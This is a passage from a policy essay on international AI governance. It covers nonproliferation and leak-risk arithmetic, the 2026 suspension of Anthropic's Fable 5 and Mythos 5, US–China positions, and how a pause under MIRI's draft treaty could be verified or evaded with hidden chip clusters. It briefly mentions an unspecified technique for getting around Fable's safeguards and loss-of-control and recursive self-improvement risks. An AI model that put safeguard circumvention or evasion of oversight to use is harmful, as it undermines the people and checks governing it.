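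A few strategists would make vulnerability part of the bargain. Mueller notes a proposal that the United States could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, so that China would know it could stop an American bid for dominance and would feel less need to act early. On this view, it is useful for inspectors to learn where the weak points are. The proposal resembles nuclear deterrence, in which each side's exposure helps to restrain the other. But Mueller doubts that the American AI industry could easily be made vulnerable enough, given its size, its spare capacity and the number of private companies that own it. A state also cannot get the full benefit of looking vulnerable while it hardens the same data centres against attack, and the aim of preventing misuse gives it strong reasons to harden them against thieves.

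## Keeping dangerous AI in few hands, and what that does to rivals

Protecting data centres against thieves is one part of nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors hold a dangerous capability or the means to build it. Nonproliferation is the most direct way to pursue the misuse aim, but it may harm the stability aim. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. The more people and organisations hold a dangerous model, the more likely it is that one of them will cause mass harm, or let the model leak to somebody who will.
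2. Governments should therefore restrict access to weights, advanced chips and the know-how for building models.
3. These restrictions leave frontier development to a few projects in a few countries.
4. States with no such project, or a weaker one, come to fear domination and may race, steal or attack in response.

If every step holds, a treaty that keeps AI from terrorists also makes conflict between governments more likely.

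### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each holder of a model has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic leak every year, and that the leaks are independent. With n holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3 percent for three holders and 39 percent for fifty. Over ten years, the chance rises to about 26 percent for three holders and more than 99 percent for fifty, so limiting the model to even a very small group mostly delays a leak.

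Leaks at different holders are not fully independent, because holders often run the same software and one undiscovered flaw can expose many of them together. If all fifty always leaked at the same moment, the yearly risk would be 1 percent, the same as for a single holder.

The 1 percent risk would probably also rise if there were fewer holders, because spies and criminals who once had fifty targets would concentrate on three. But each holder's risk would have to reach about 15 percent a year before three holders were as dangerous as fifty, so the extra attention from thieves weakens the case for few holders but doesn't overturn it.

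Differences between holders matter more than their number. If 47 of the fifty holders are careful, with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent each, and three are careless, with a yearly risk of 10 percent each, the total yearly risk is about 30 percent. Expelling the three careless holders would bring it below 5 percent, while expelling all 47 careful ones would bring it down only to 27 percent. A treaty that sets a security standard may therefore reduce risk more than one that limits the number of holders, and it need not exclude any state that meets the standard.

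### Delaying the spread of a capability

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to restrict access to dangerous AI by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building safeguards into the models themselves. The policy researcher Helen Toner summarises their plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* and disagrees with it. She accepts that a single AI-assisted attack could kill thousands or even millions of people, but she doesn't think governments can indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading.

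Toner argues that training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. She therefore separates frontier targets, such as the largest training runs, from fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Governments can watch the frontier because it stays expensive, but a fixed capability gets cheaper until almost anyone can have it.

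She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspection regime would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies prepare for AI-driven hacking. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, including a delay of months or years before developers publish the weights of comparable models.

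To serve the misuse aim, a treaty's release rule would then need to delay the spread of each dangerous capability for as long as defenders need, and allow it after that. A state that has to wait two years for a capability also has less reason for alarm than one that can never have it, unless two years is long enough for someone else to gain a decisive lead.

Toner says that if several new threats arrive within a few years, the buffers may be too short, and she is pessimistic about the world's chances in that case. She also says her argument does not apply to frontier targets or to the risk of AI taking over, where people have no comparable experience of adapting. Chip export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement, but they can plausibly limit how many actors build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

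If she is right, nonproliferation tools suit the loss-of-control and stability aims better than the misuse aim that is usually used to justify them. Toner suspects that some advocates talk about terrorists because fear of an AI takeover sounds eccentric. When a state defends chip controls as a measure against terrorism but they do little to stop terrorists, a rival government may instead conclude that the controls are really meant to hold it back.

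Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, shorten the buffer. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say these models are rapidly closing the gap with closed ones. Nobody can recall them, and users can remove their safeguards with a little further training. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, although developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. In the leak calculation, one developer that publishes its weights makes the number of holders unlimited, and every other developer's security stops mattering for models that capable.

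Delay is still useful as open models spread, as long as the most dangerous models stay closed for a while first. But the spread of open models determines who has to take part. Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open models, and an article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. A serious release rule therefore needs Beijing's cooperation, which is hard to ask for while treating China as one of the actors that must be denied the technology.

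### Concentration with and without a treaty

Some concentration of AI would happen even if governments restricted nothing, so trailing states would still have something to fear. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager note that frontier models are very expensive to train but can cost as little as a few cents per use to run. This favours large firms, and a firm with the best model may use it to improve the next one faster than its competitors can.

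Restrictions still make it harder for a state that is behind to catch up. In an open market, it can buy chips and hire engineers. Export controls close off that route, and the state can see that this was deliberate. How much it resents this should depend on whether it ever expected to compete. A small country that rents its AI from abroad loses little when chip controls tighten, while a great power loses its main means of closing the gap.

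The restrictions that governments support are likely to change as the race develops. Emery-Xu and colleagues reason that a state unsure of winning will favour rules that limit the race and protect the losers, but that as it grows more confident, it will prefer rules that limit who else may have the technology. A nonproliferation proposal from the leading country is therefore weak evidence that it cares about misuse, since it would have reason to propose the same thing if it cared only about its lead.

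### Fewer sites, each harder to enter

Concentrating frontier AI in a handful of projects makes part of the verifier's job easier, because inspectors have fewer places to visit and fewer suspects when something goes wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that tracking chips across borders is less intrusive than checking what a country does with them at home. They also argue that cheating by outsiders matters less, just as the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

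The sites that remain will be much more secretive. A laboratory that wants to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying its weights will admit few people, ban outside equipment and let very little data leave the building. Nearly every precaution against theft also obstructs inspectors, who want to enter, attach a device or run a test, and take the results away. The laboratory also has no sure way of telling an inspector from a spy.

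The release rule runs into this difficulty because somebody has to check that the weights are secure, and a useful audit would find where the defences are weakest. That information would be worth something to a rival even if there were fifty mediocre models, but with only three exceptional ones it could be worth more than any other secret the developer has. Concentration therefore gives inspectors fewer sites to visit but worsens the tradeoff between transparency and security.

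A state could reduce the problem by letting its own agency, or an ally's, audit a laboratory's security and report only whether it passed. This may be enough for the misuse aim, since the auditing state also wants to keep the weights from terrorists. It does not help a rival that suspects the same state of running a secret military project nearby.

### Fewer projects, and perhaps a sharper race

Concentrating dangerous AI in fewer projects can reduce the risk of losing control because fewer developers could make the fatal mistake. If ten projects each have an independent 2 percent chance of creating an uncontrollable system, the total risk is about 18 percent. With three projects, it is about 6 percent. An inspectorate with limited staff could also watch three projects much more closely than ten.

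But the three developers may behave differently from the ten. If competition raises the risk each one takes above about 6.5 percent, roughly a threefold increase in this example, the smaller field becomes more dangerous than the larger one. Nobody has measured these probabilities.

The size of the lead probably matters more than the number of projects. A developer can stop to fix a safety problem without losing its place only if it is far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that a ceiling on training could keep many competitors close together, each tempted to cheat or skip precautions. They also warn against denying a rival only part of its computing power. A state that is short of chips and afraid for its security may decide that it can't spare any for safety.

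Even a comfortable lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of slowing AI development globally. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he also wanted the United States to preserve its lead by continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The next day President Trump played down government intervention to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chip controls can give a government room to be cautious, but the Trump administration's stated preference was to use its lead to win.

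According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the long-run value of nonproliferation depends on whether the incentive to take risks levels off. It did with nuclear weapons. Once a country could be sure of striking back after an attack, another warhead added little, and the superpowers could agree to have fewer. A small club of AI developers might likewise become stable if they find a reliable way to control a class of AI systems and more dangerous designs offer only modest gains. But if each advance keeps offering a large reward for taking another risk, reducing the number of developers only delays the disaster.

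### Clubs, monopolies and joint projects

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules (professional bodies, national governments or international organisations) and when the rules apply (during the technology's development, spread or use). They consider four arrangements potentially viable for restraining states' military use of AI. One sets verifiable limits on development, as the training ceiling does. The other three would leave the most advanced AI in few hands: a nonproliferation club, an international monopoly, or the hegemony of whichever state gets furthest ahead.

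Joint projects come in two versions, and the difference between them is important for the stability aim.

| Arrangement | Who builds frontier models | What outsiders need to verify | Who has most reason to fear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation club | A few great powers, separately | That chips and weights do not reach non-members | Non-members, and any member that is falling behind |
| International monopoly | One international body | That nobody else has the means to compete | Any state that expects a rival to capture the body |
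| Joint project including rivals | The rivals together | That no partner has a secret project of its own | States outside the partnership |
| Joint project of allies | One bloc | Whatever the bloc chooses to show | The great power outside the bloc |

The nonproliferation club, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+ after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, combines restrictions on non-members, compensation for them, and rules for how members use the technology. Non-members might get access to powerful models over the internet or a share of the profits, much as states that renounced nuclear weapons receive help with nuclear energy. Of the arrangements that bind several states, it is the only one with a strong precedent. Governments can also begin without much consent from others, as the United States did with its chip export controls.

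Clubs tend to weaken over time because firms inside want to sell to customers outside, and great powers ignore violations by their allies. After the Cold War, a looser arrangement replaced the strict export controls that Western countries had maintained against the Soviet bloc. Compensating excluded countries may also fail if they need the restricted chips for ordinary business, because sharing the benefits of AI would then require giving them the means to build it.

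The club appeals to great powers because it spares them intrusive inspection. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that members might disclose little more than their military doctrines to one another. That could be enough to keep AI from terrorists, but checking the no-hidden-lead rule requires evidence about what the members themselves are building, which the club is designed not to collect.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). AI has uses throughout the economy, unlike nuclear technology, which has one dominant strategic use. AI also has no input that its owners can withhold as completely as the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number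 of chips needed. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Horowitz and Kahn's point about inputs is strong against a permanent ban on a fixed capability, for the reasons Toner gives. It is weaker against limits on the number of frontier projects, because these projects still need more chips than smugglers could easily supply. Horowitz and Kahn also say that export controls give the controlling country a limited period of time, which may be enough for a treaty that aims at delay. Standards bodies would do much less for the stability aim, since Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that rules for civilian AI can restrain a race between armed forces.

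Horowitz and Kahn claim that AI's value is gradual, but they do not pursue what this implies for the conflict between aims. If falling slightly behind does only slight harm, a trailing state has little reason to attack, and keeping AI in few hands does not threaten stability much. They allow that superintelligence might be different and give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. But a state that expects a decisive breakthrough will treat being excluded as an emergency, even if the breakthrough never comes.

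An international monopoly on dangerous AI would try to remove the rivalry by preventing any rival from winning. The model is the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by advisers to the American government. The report concluded that inspection alone could not provide security against nuclear weapons, because inspectors would constantly be arguing about which nuclear work was innocent. It therefore proposed that an international authority control uranium and thorium, including the mines. Anyone else with a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose.

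Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an international body could control the supply of advanced chips and run the only frontier AI projects. Inspectors would then need to check only whether a state had a forbidden cluster, not what it was computing. This is an advantage over the training ceiling, which leaves large clusters in national hands and so requires inspectors to verify how they are used.

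However, the historical precedent failed. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version of the plan to the United Nations in 1946, with penalties that the Security Council's permanent members could not veto. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the American weapons banned first and rejected the plan. A leading AI state would face the same quarrel over whether it must hand over its models before or after its rival submits to inspection.

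A monopoly would also make states fear domination by the institution rather than by a rival state, since whoever captured the institution would control the world's most powerful AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries in particular to hesitate. They discuss putting the institution's data centres where every major power could attack them, or requiring several powers to consent before a training run can start.

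Even a successful monopoly on frontier AI would not prevent misuse by itself. If a modest model can help someone make a biological weapon, giving an international body a much better model does not remove that danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that some form of global verification would also be needed in that case. The less invasive monitoring that makes a monopoly attractive is therefore possible mainly when the danger comes from frontier models.

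Their present-day example of the monopoly approach is a joint project, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. They speculate that the United States and the European Union could pool their resources and get so far ahead that even other great powers would give up. That outcome would serve the misuse and loss-of-control aims quite well. But China might respond by speeding up, stealing the weights or attacking while it still could, and the plan depends on China doing none of these. Including China in the project would relieve that fear, but it would also give each partner's engineers a close view of the other's methods.

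During the Second World War, Niels Bohr proposed the opposite extreme, urging Franklin Roosevelt to share nuclear secrets with the Soviet Union in exchange for an open world in which no country had reason to suspect another of keeping secrets. The AI counterpart would be to publish everything. This would do much to prevent hidden leads, but it would also give every terrorist group the best model available. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore reject this approach if AI ever lets one person cause enormous destruction.

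### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Companies can restrict who holds a model more tightly than they restrict who uses it. Anthropic offered its most capable model of mid-2026 in two tiers. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Fable had strong safeguards against uses such as hacking, while Mythos went to a narrower group of customers. Anthropic kept the weights, so it remained the only holder however many people used the model. Such access is also the most practical compensation a nonproliferation club could offer outsiders.

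On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Khawam explains that the Commerce Department had required a licence to export the models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

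The reason for the directive is still partly unclear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that the company understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因* (2026) relays a Semafor report that part of the motive was suspected access to Mythos by a group linked to China.

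On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, more than 100 of them according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later.

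The episode is encouraging for the misuse aim in one respect, because a government cut off a model worldwide within hours, which nobody could have done if the weights had been published. But the order was crude. It sorted people by nationality, although an American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one, and it took the model away from the defenders who were using it to fix software.

The effect on any future bargain may be worse. A country that agreed to rent frontier AI instead of building it would depend on another government to maintain its access. In June, Anthropic's foreign customers lost access without warning after the company received the directive. Benefit-sharing would need stronger guarantees, such as a treaty commitment that the supplier can suspend access only for stated reasons and with a right of appeal.

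The order would also have complicated verification. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before release. A rule against access by foreign nationals, read literally, excludes even testers from a close ally. It would also exclude most members of an international inspectorate, because they would be foreign nationals in the country they were inspecting.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that American companies in general began releasing models differently in June. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited for approval before releasing it more widely. Conner thinks companies could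 not realistically refuse after the government's treatment of Anthropic. Much of the system is secret. The order called for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, and the government declined to publish the finished framework. In October, Conner was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which models the system covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

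This secrecy has a defensible purpose, because a published benchmark could show attackers which skills matter most. But a foreign government cannot tell whether the thresholds are meant to limit danger or to preserve an American advantage, so the United States could have an excellent misuse policy and be unable to show it to a rival.

### How it looks from Beijing

China publicly champions open AI, but according to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026), it privately fears Mythos, a closed American model that it cannot use. This is close to what the argument about concentration predicts, because China fears a particular model with strong hacking abilities, controlled by a company that has to follow its government's orders.

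Beijing has responded partly by imitation. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials discussed export limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, along with tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about Mythos had strengthened the case for such measures. If China went ahead, fewer people abroad could obtain its best models, which might give the world a longer adaptation buffer. The two governments would then have formed something like a nonproliferation club out of mutual suspicion, with no agreement and no way to check what the other was holding back.

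Chinese officials describe the American measures as an attempt to hold China back. ABC News reports that the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", and that the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that in October, after Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, the ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies.

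These statements are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because even a government that felt no fear would protest against measures that cost its companies money. American officials also have grievances that do not depend on a wish to dominate. In September, three security agencies accused Chinese developers of maliciously extracting capabilities from American models by a technique called distillation. China's Commerce Ministry defended distillation as common practice in the industry.

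Amodei's essay contains the same tension, since he calls for denying China chips but also says that slowing AI down will require China's cooperation. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its computing power.

One possible answer is a narrow deal in which the United States and China each secure their own model weights and delay risky releases. Terrorists with AI could harm both countries, and neither would need chips from the other to take these steps. Even the ministry's October protest urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. A deal on the training ceiling would be harder, because a ceiling set while China is short of chips could lock in the American lead. China would probably ask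 for chips, or for a limit low enough to bind the United States first.

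## What verifying a pause on AI development requires

A pause is an agreed halt or ceiling on frontier development that lasts for a fixed period or until certain conditions are met. A training limit low enough to constrain the United States would also stop nearly every other developer, which would amount to a pause. Supporters of a pause mostly want to prevent loss of control.

An inspector checking the release rule can start from a public event, the release of a model, and check whether the model passed its tests first. But a state would break a pause in secret, so the verifier has to establish that no company, army or intelligence service in the other country is training a forbidden model or inventing a cheaper way to train one. The verifier has to rule this out even at undeclared sites and sites that foreigners do not normally enter.

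*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what verifying a pause would involve. It is a draft agreement of fifteen articles from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The agreement would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, for decades if necessary. It would forbid training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The paper's figures for the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, can be used to estimate how small a hidden cluster could break that limit and how likely somebody is to find it.

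| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |

Baker and colleagues designed their checks for violations that occupy thousands of chips for several months, but a thousand chips could exceed MIRI's limit in less than two weeks. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even if inspectors found 99 percent of the lower number, the remaining 1,000 chips would be enough to exceed the limit.

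A training run could exceed the limit and still fall far short of producing a superintelligence. Several models that anyone could download in 2025 had already used more computation than the draft allows, and a run at 100 times the limit would take 1,000 chips more than three years. The limit is low because algorithms improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, and at that rate, 1,000 chips five years from now could do what 243,000 can do today. If a pause relied only on counting chips, verifiers would need to find ever smaller clusters, so the draft also restricts research.

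### The MIRI draft, measure by measure

The treaty would have an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, and a technical body to coordinate inspections.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. A developer seeking approval must show the technical body all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list and then agree to the run in writing. The technical body can also demand copies of the model during and after training.

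The approved list limits what a rival can learn, because the techniques on it are already known. The training data is more sensitive, because an army that wanted to train a medium-sized model on its own radar images would have to show them to the country whose aircraft they might depict. This hurts the stability aim. The technical body would also hold copies of other countries' models, which gives thieves one more place to steal them from. That matters for the misuse aim if a model is specialised in a field like virology.

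**Chips.** Within 120 days, each state must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities, though an appendix to the draft allows two years for clusters of fewer than 100 H100s. The state gives the technical body a register of the chips' locations, quantities, serial numbers and interconnections, updates it every 90 days, and announces transfers two weeks ahead. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

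This register would also serve as a target list, which Scher and colleagues partly intend. They want the chips in fewer places so that other states can disable them if a government breaks the treaty. Another article of the treaty permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Disclosing where the chips are therefore serves the loss-of-control aim by deterring cheating, but a state that fears attack for some other reason would be showing its enemy where to strike. Inspecting chip factories creates a similar commercial problem, because a handful of companies hold manufacturing secrets that the United States wants to keep from China.

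Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of electricity and network traffic would show whether a declared cluster was training a model or only running one. Operators would report their workloads, and the technical body could rerun some of them to check. If the body still could not tell what the chips were doing, the chips would have to be switched off. The draft also allows devices that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. Any army that relied on such chips would have to consider the risk that an enemy could learn to use these devices.

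Military sites get more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces may want no monitoring, and that unequal treatment could look unfair. Limiting inspectors' access helps prevent leaks that could undermine stability, but it weakens verification at the sites where a government could most easily hide a project.

The draft restricts research on better training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that could easily resume it. The top AI companies together have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues cite a common belief that only a few hundred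 people are critical to frontier work.

Those numbers make the task conceivable, but a list of the few hundred people who matter most would help a foreign intelligence service recruit or threaten them. The auditors would also come across unpublished ideas for training models cheaply. If those ideas spread, they would help a rival build a hidden lead and help smaller groups build dangerous models, so this measure can hurt the stability and misuse aims. It can also hurt the loss-of-control aim, since the pause would be harder to enforce once the ideas leaked. Interviews may not uncover much, because the draft lets the researcher's own government oversee them, and few people would confess to a secret state project in front of a state official.

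When there is credible evidence of a violation, a state must open the suspected site to a challenge inspection within 24 hours. Each country can receive up to 20 of these inspections a year. However, the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. This protects their secrets, but it means neither can count on the check it would most want to use on the other.

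The draft relies on spying to fill the gap. Governments promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensing, or to hide things from them. They must also offer asylum to people who report violations. Such informants might be the only way to learn about a project inside a military base. But a government that has to tolerate foreign contact with its weapons scientists will worry about what else those scientists are reporting.

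Coe and Vaynman suggested that a neutral body could see everything and tell each side only whether the other was complying. MIRI's draft does nearly the opposite. Its technical body may not withhold any information from the United States or China, because Scher and colleagues expect each to insist on doing its own analysis. They are probably right, but this means that each country gets whatever the inspectors learn about the other.

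### Breadth and depth of access

Breadth is the number of places a verifier has to check, and depth is how much it has to see in each. Supporters of a halt can argue that because a halt is a clear-cut rule, verifying it takes breadth but little depth, whereas verifying a rule that allows "safe" development takes both.

| Rule | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off every large AI cluster | All clusters, declared or hidden | Whether the chips have power |
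| Run existing models but train nothing | All clusters | Enough to tell running from training |
| Train up to a ceiling with approved methods | All clusters | Code, data and methods of the larger runs |
| Keep developing as long as it is safe | All clusters | All of the above, plus test results, safeguards and often the model |
| Stop research into better algorithms | Wherever skilled people work | What they are working on |

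The argument is largely right for hardware. Anyone can see that a chip has no power, and distinguishing training from use doesn't require reading the model. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would do much to prevent training. A rule that permits safe development needs verification as broad as a pause does, because a developer whose model fails the tests could continue somewhere else.

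The argument fails for research. A threshold can separate 10²³ operations from 10²⁵, but no similar threshold separates work on a better medical model from work on a better general one, so an auditor has to understand the work to classify it. MIRI's draft therefore requires deeper inspection than the word "halt" suggests.

Even a shallow inspection can also expose secrets unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues say that anyone inside a data centre will know immediately what it is. If the suspected building turns out to be a command bunker, the inspectors will recognise that too, and an innocent state will have revealed what the building is for.

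The later a pause begins, the more intrusive its verification must be. MIRI's draft can let existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Once models can do that research, a cluster that trains nothing may still defeat the purpose of the pause, so inspectors have to know what its models are working on. Scher and colleagues concede that this would require more invasive measures. In June 2026 Anthropic raised the prospect of a pause because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, so MIRI's assumption that models cannot speed up research much may already be out of date.

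### Is superintelligence easier to inspect than other AI?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree with Vaynman and Volpe that states are unlikely to control AI in general. But they argue that superintelligence is different, with a milder tradeoff between transparency and security.

Katzke and Futerman first claim that an attempt to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI work, because it would need the very largest data centres. Satellites can already see these, so a country reveals little by admitting that they exist. The claim is plausible for a project at the frontier, but the companies that might build superintelligence train their commercial models in the same kind of building, and nobody can tell from outside which model will be dangerous. A ceiling on all large training runs removes the need to tell them apart, but it also rules out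 the civilian products that depend on such runs. Katzke and Futerman also admit in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make the project much harder to spot. MIRI's low ceiling and research ban are designed for that possibility.

They next claim that no economy or army depends on superintelligence, because it does not exist yet, so an inspector looking for it should learn little about anything else. That is true of the finished system, but inspectors would be examining chips, data centres and staff that already exist and do other work. Claude, for example, serves businesses and the public and has also run on a Top Secret American network. The more governments rely on current models, the more an inspector learns by watching the hardware that runs them.

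Katzke and Futerman suggest that states keep the clusters that could train a superintelligence apart from those that run military AI, so that foreigners can inspect the first group without seeing the second. This would work well if military clusters were small, but a large one could also be used for training, and someone would have to check that it wasn't. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips now often share buildings with ordinary computers, so separating them would also take time and money.

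The last part of the argument is that verification does not need to be close to perfect. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather stop than race as long as the other stops too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both stop and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a state thinks the other is complying with probability p. It expects 10p from stopping and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should stop whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

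That result is sensitive to the payoff of 2 for a state that cheats alone. If that payoff is T instead, the state should comply only if it is at least 1/(11 − T) confident that its rival is complying. At T = 9 it needs 50 percent confidence, at T = 9.5 it needs 67 percent, and above 10 it should cheat however good the inspectors are. Katzke and Futerman think T is low because the winner of a race might lose control of its AI or see a small group use it to seize power at home. A government that trusts its engineers will estimate a much higher T.

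They also concede that there may be other reasons to want strong verification, such as stopping malicious use by non-state groups. The concession should go further, because a state could have good reason to stay in the treaty at their threshold even if the world wasn't safe. Two governments could rationally keep complying while each thought the other was probably cheating. If either was right, and one secret project could produce an uncontrollable system, the treaty would have failed at its main purpose. Verification that is good enough for the stability aim may therefore be much too weak for the loss-of-control aim.

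### What a pause would do to the rivalry

A pause helps stability most directly by ending the race. If neither side is building a decisive system, neither has a reason to attack before the other finishes.

It is harder to say who would be ahead when the race stopped. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the best American models about seven months ahead of China's. Scher and colleagues say that their treaty would cede the American lead, and it would in the sense that American companies could no longer use their better chips to extend it. But everyone could keep running the models they had when the treaty began, and no state would gain access to another's models without the owner's permission. The United States would therefore keep the better models, and China could not train new ones large enough to match them, so each government could complain to its public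 that the other had won.

The draft offers China access to AI chips, which China would probably demand. Sales of AI chips between members are presumed approved, subject to monitoring. Sales of chipmaking equipment have no such presumption and need the Executive Council's consent, so the United States could still block them.

A pause also makes cheating more rewarding, which raises T in the trust dilemma. A secret project that would have to outpace public ones in a race has no competition during a pause, so its lead grows by a month for each month the pause lasts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

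Cheating could also be quick, because MIRI's draft leaves the chips in existence. Destroying them and the factories that make them might give other states a decade or more of warning, but would also end the everyday use of AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips, watch them closely and threaten force. Members would promise not to treat a measured strike under the treaty as a provocation, but neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own data centre. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of such a conflict might be enough to enforce the treaty, but only if both governments share their view of how dangerous the race is.

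Scher and colleagues nevertheless claim that a halt would serve all three aims, since it would reduce misuse and geopolitical instability as well as the risk of losing control. The research ban is the strongest part of their case on misuse. Toner objected to nonproliferation on the grounds that any given capability soon becomes cheap. If work on better algorithms stopped, the price of a given capability would fall more slowly and defenders would have longer to prepare.

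A halt does much less to limit the use of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using those whose weights are public. It also leaves training below 10²² FLOP unsupervised. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in about a week, and removing a model's safeguards takes much less. Inspectors who count large clusters would therefore not detect a terrorist who kept using a good open model.

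For stability, the claim depends on both governments sharing MIRI's view of the danger. If both believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, the leader loses little by stopping, and cheating is foolish. If one of them doubts this, it will see the same treaty as a trick to hold it back. Many people do doubt it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) points out that three years after the 2023 calls for a pause, humans are still here and American unemployment is 4.3 percent. This is weak evidence about systems not yet built, but a sceptical government could easily find it persuasive.

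### When a pause should end

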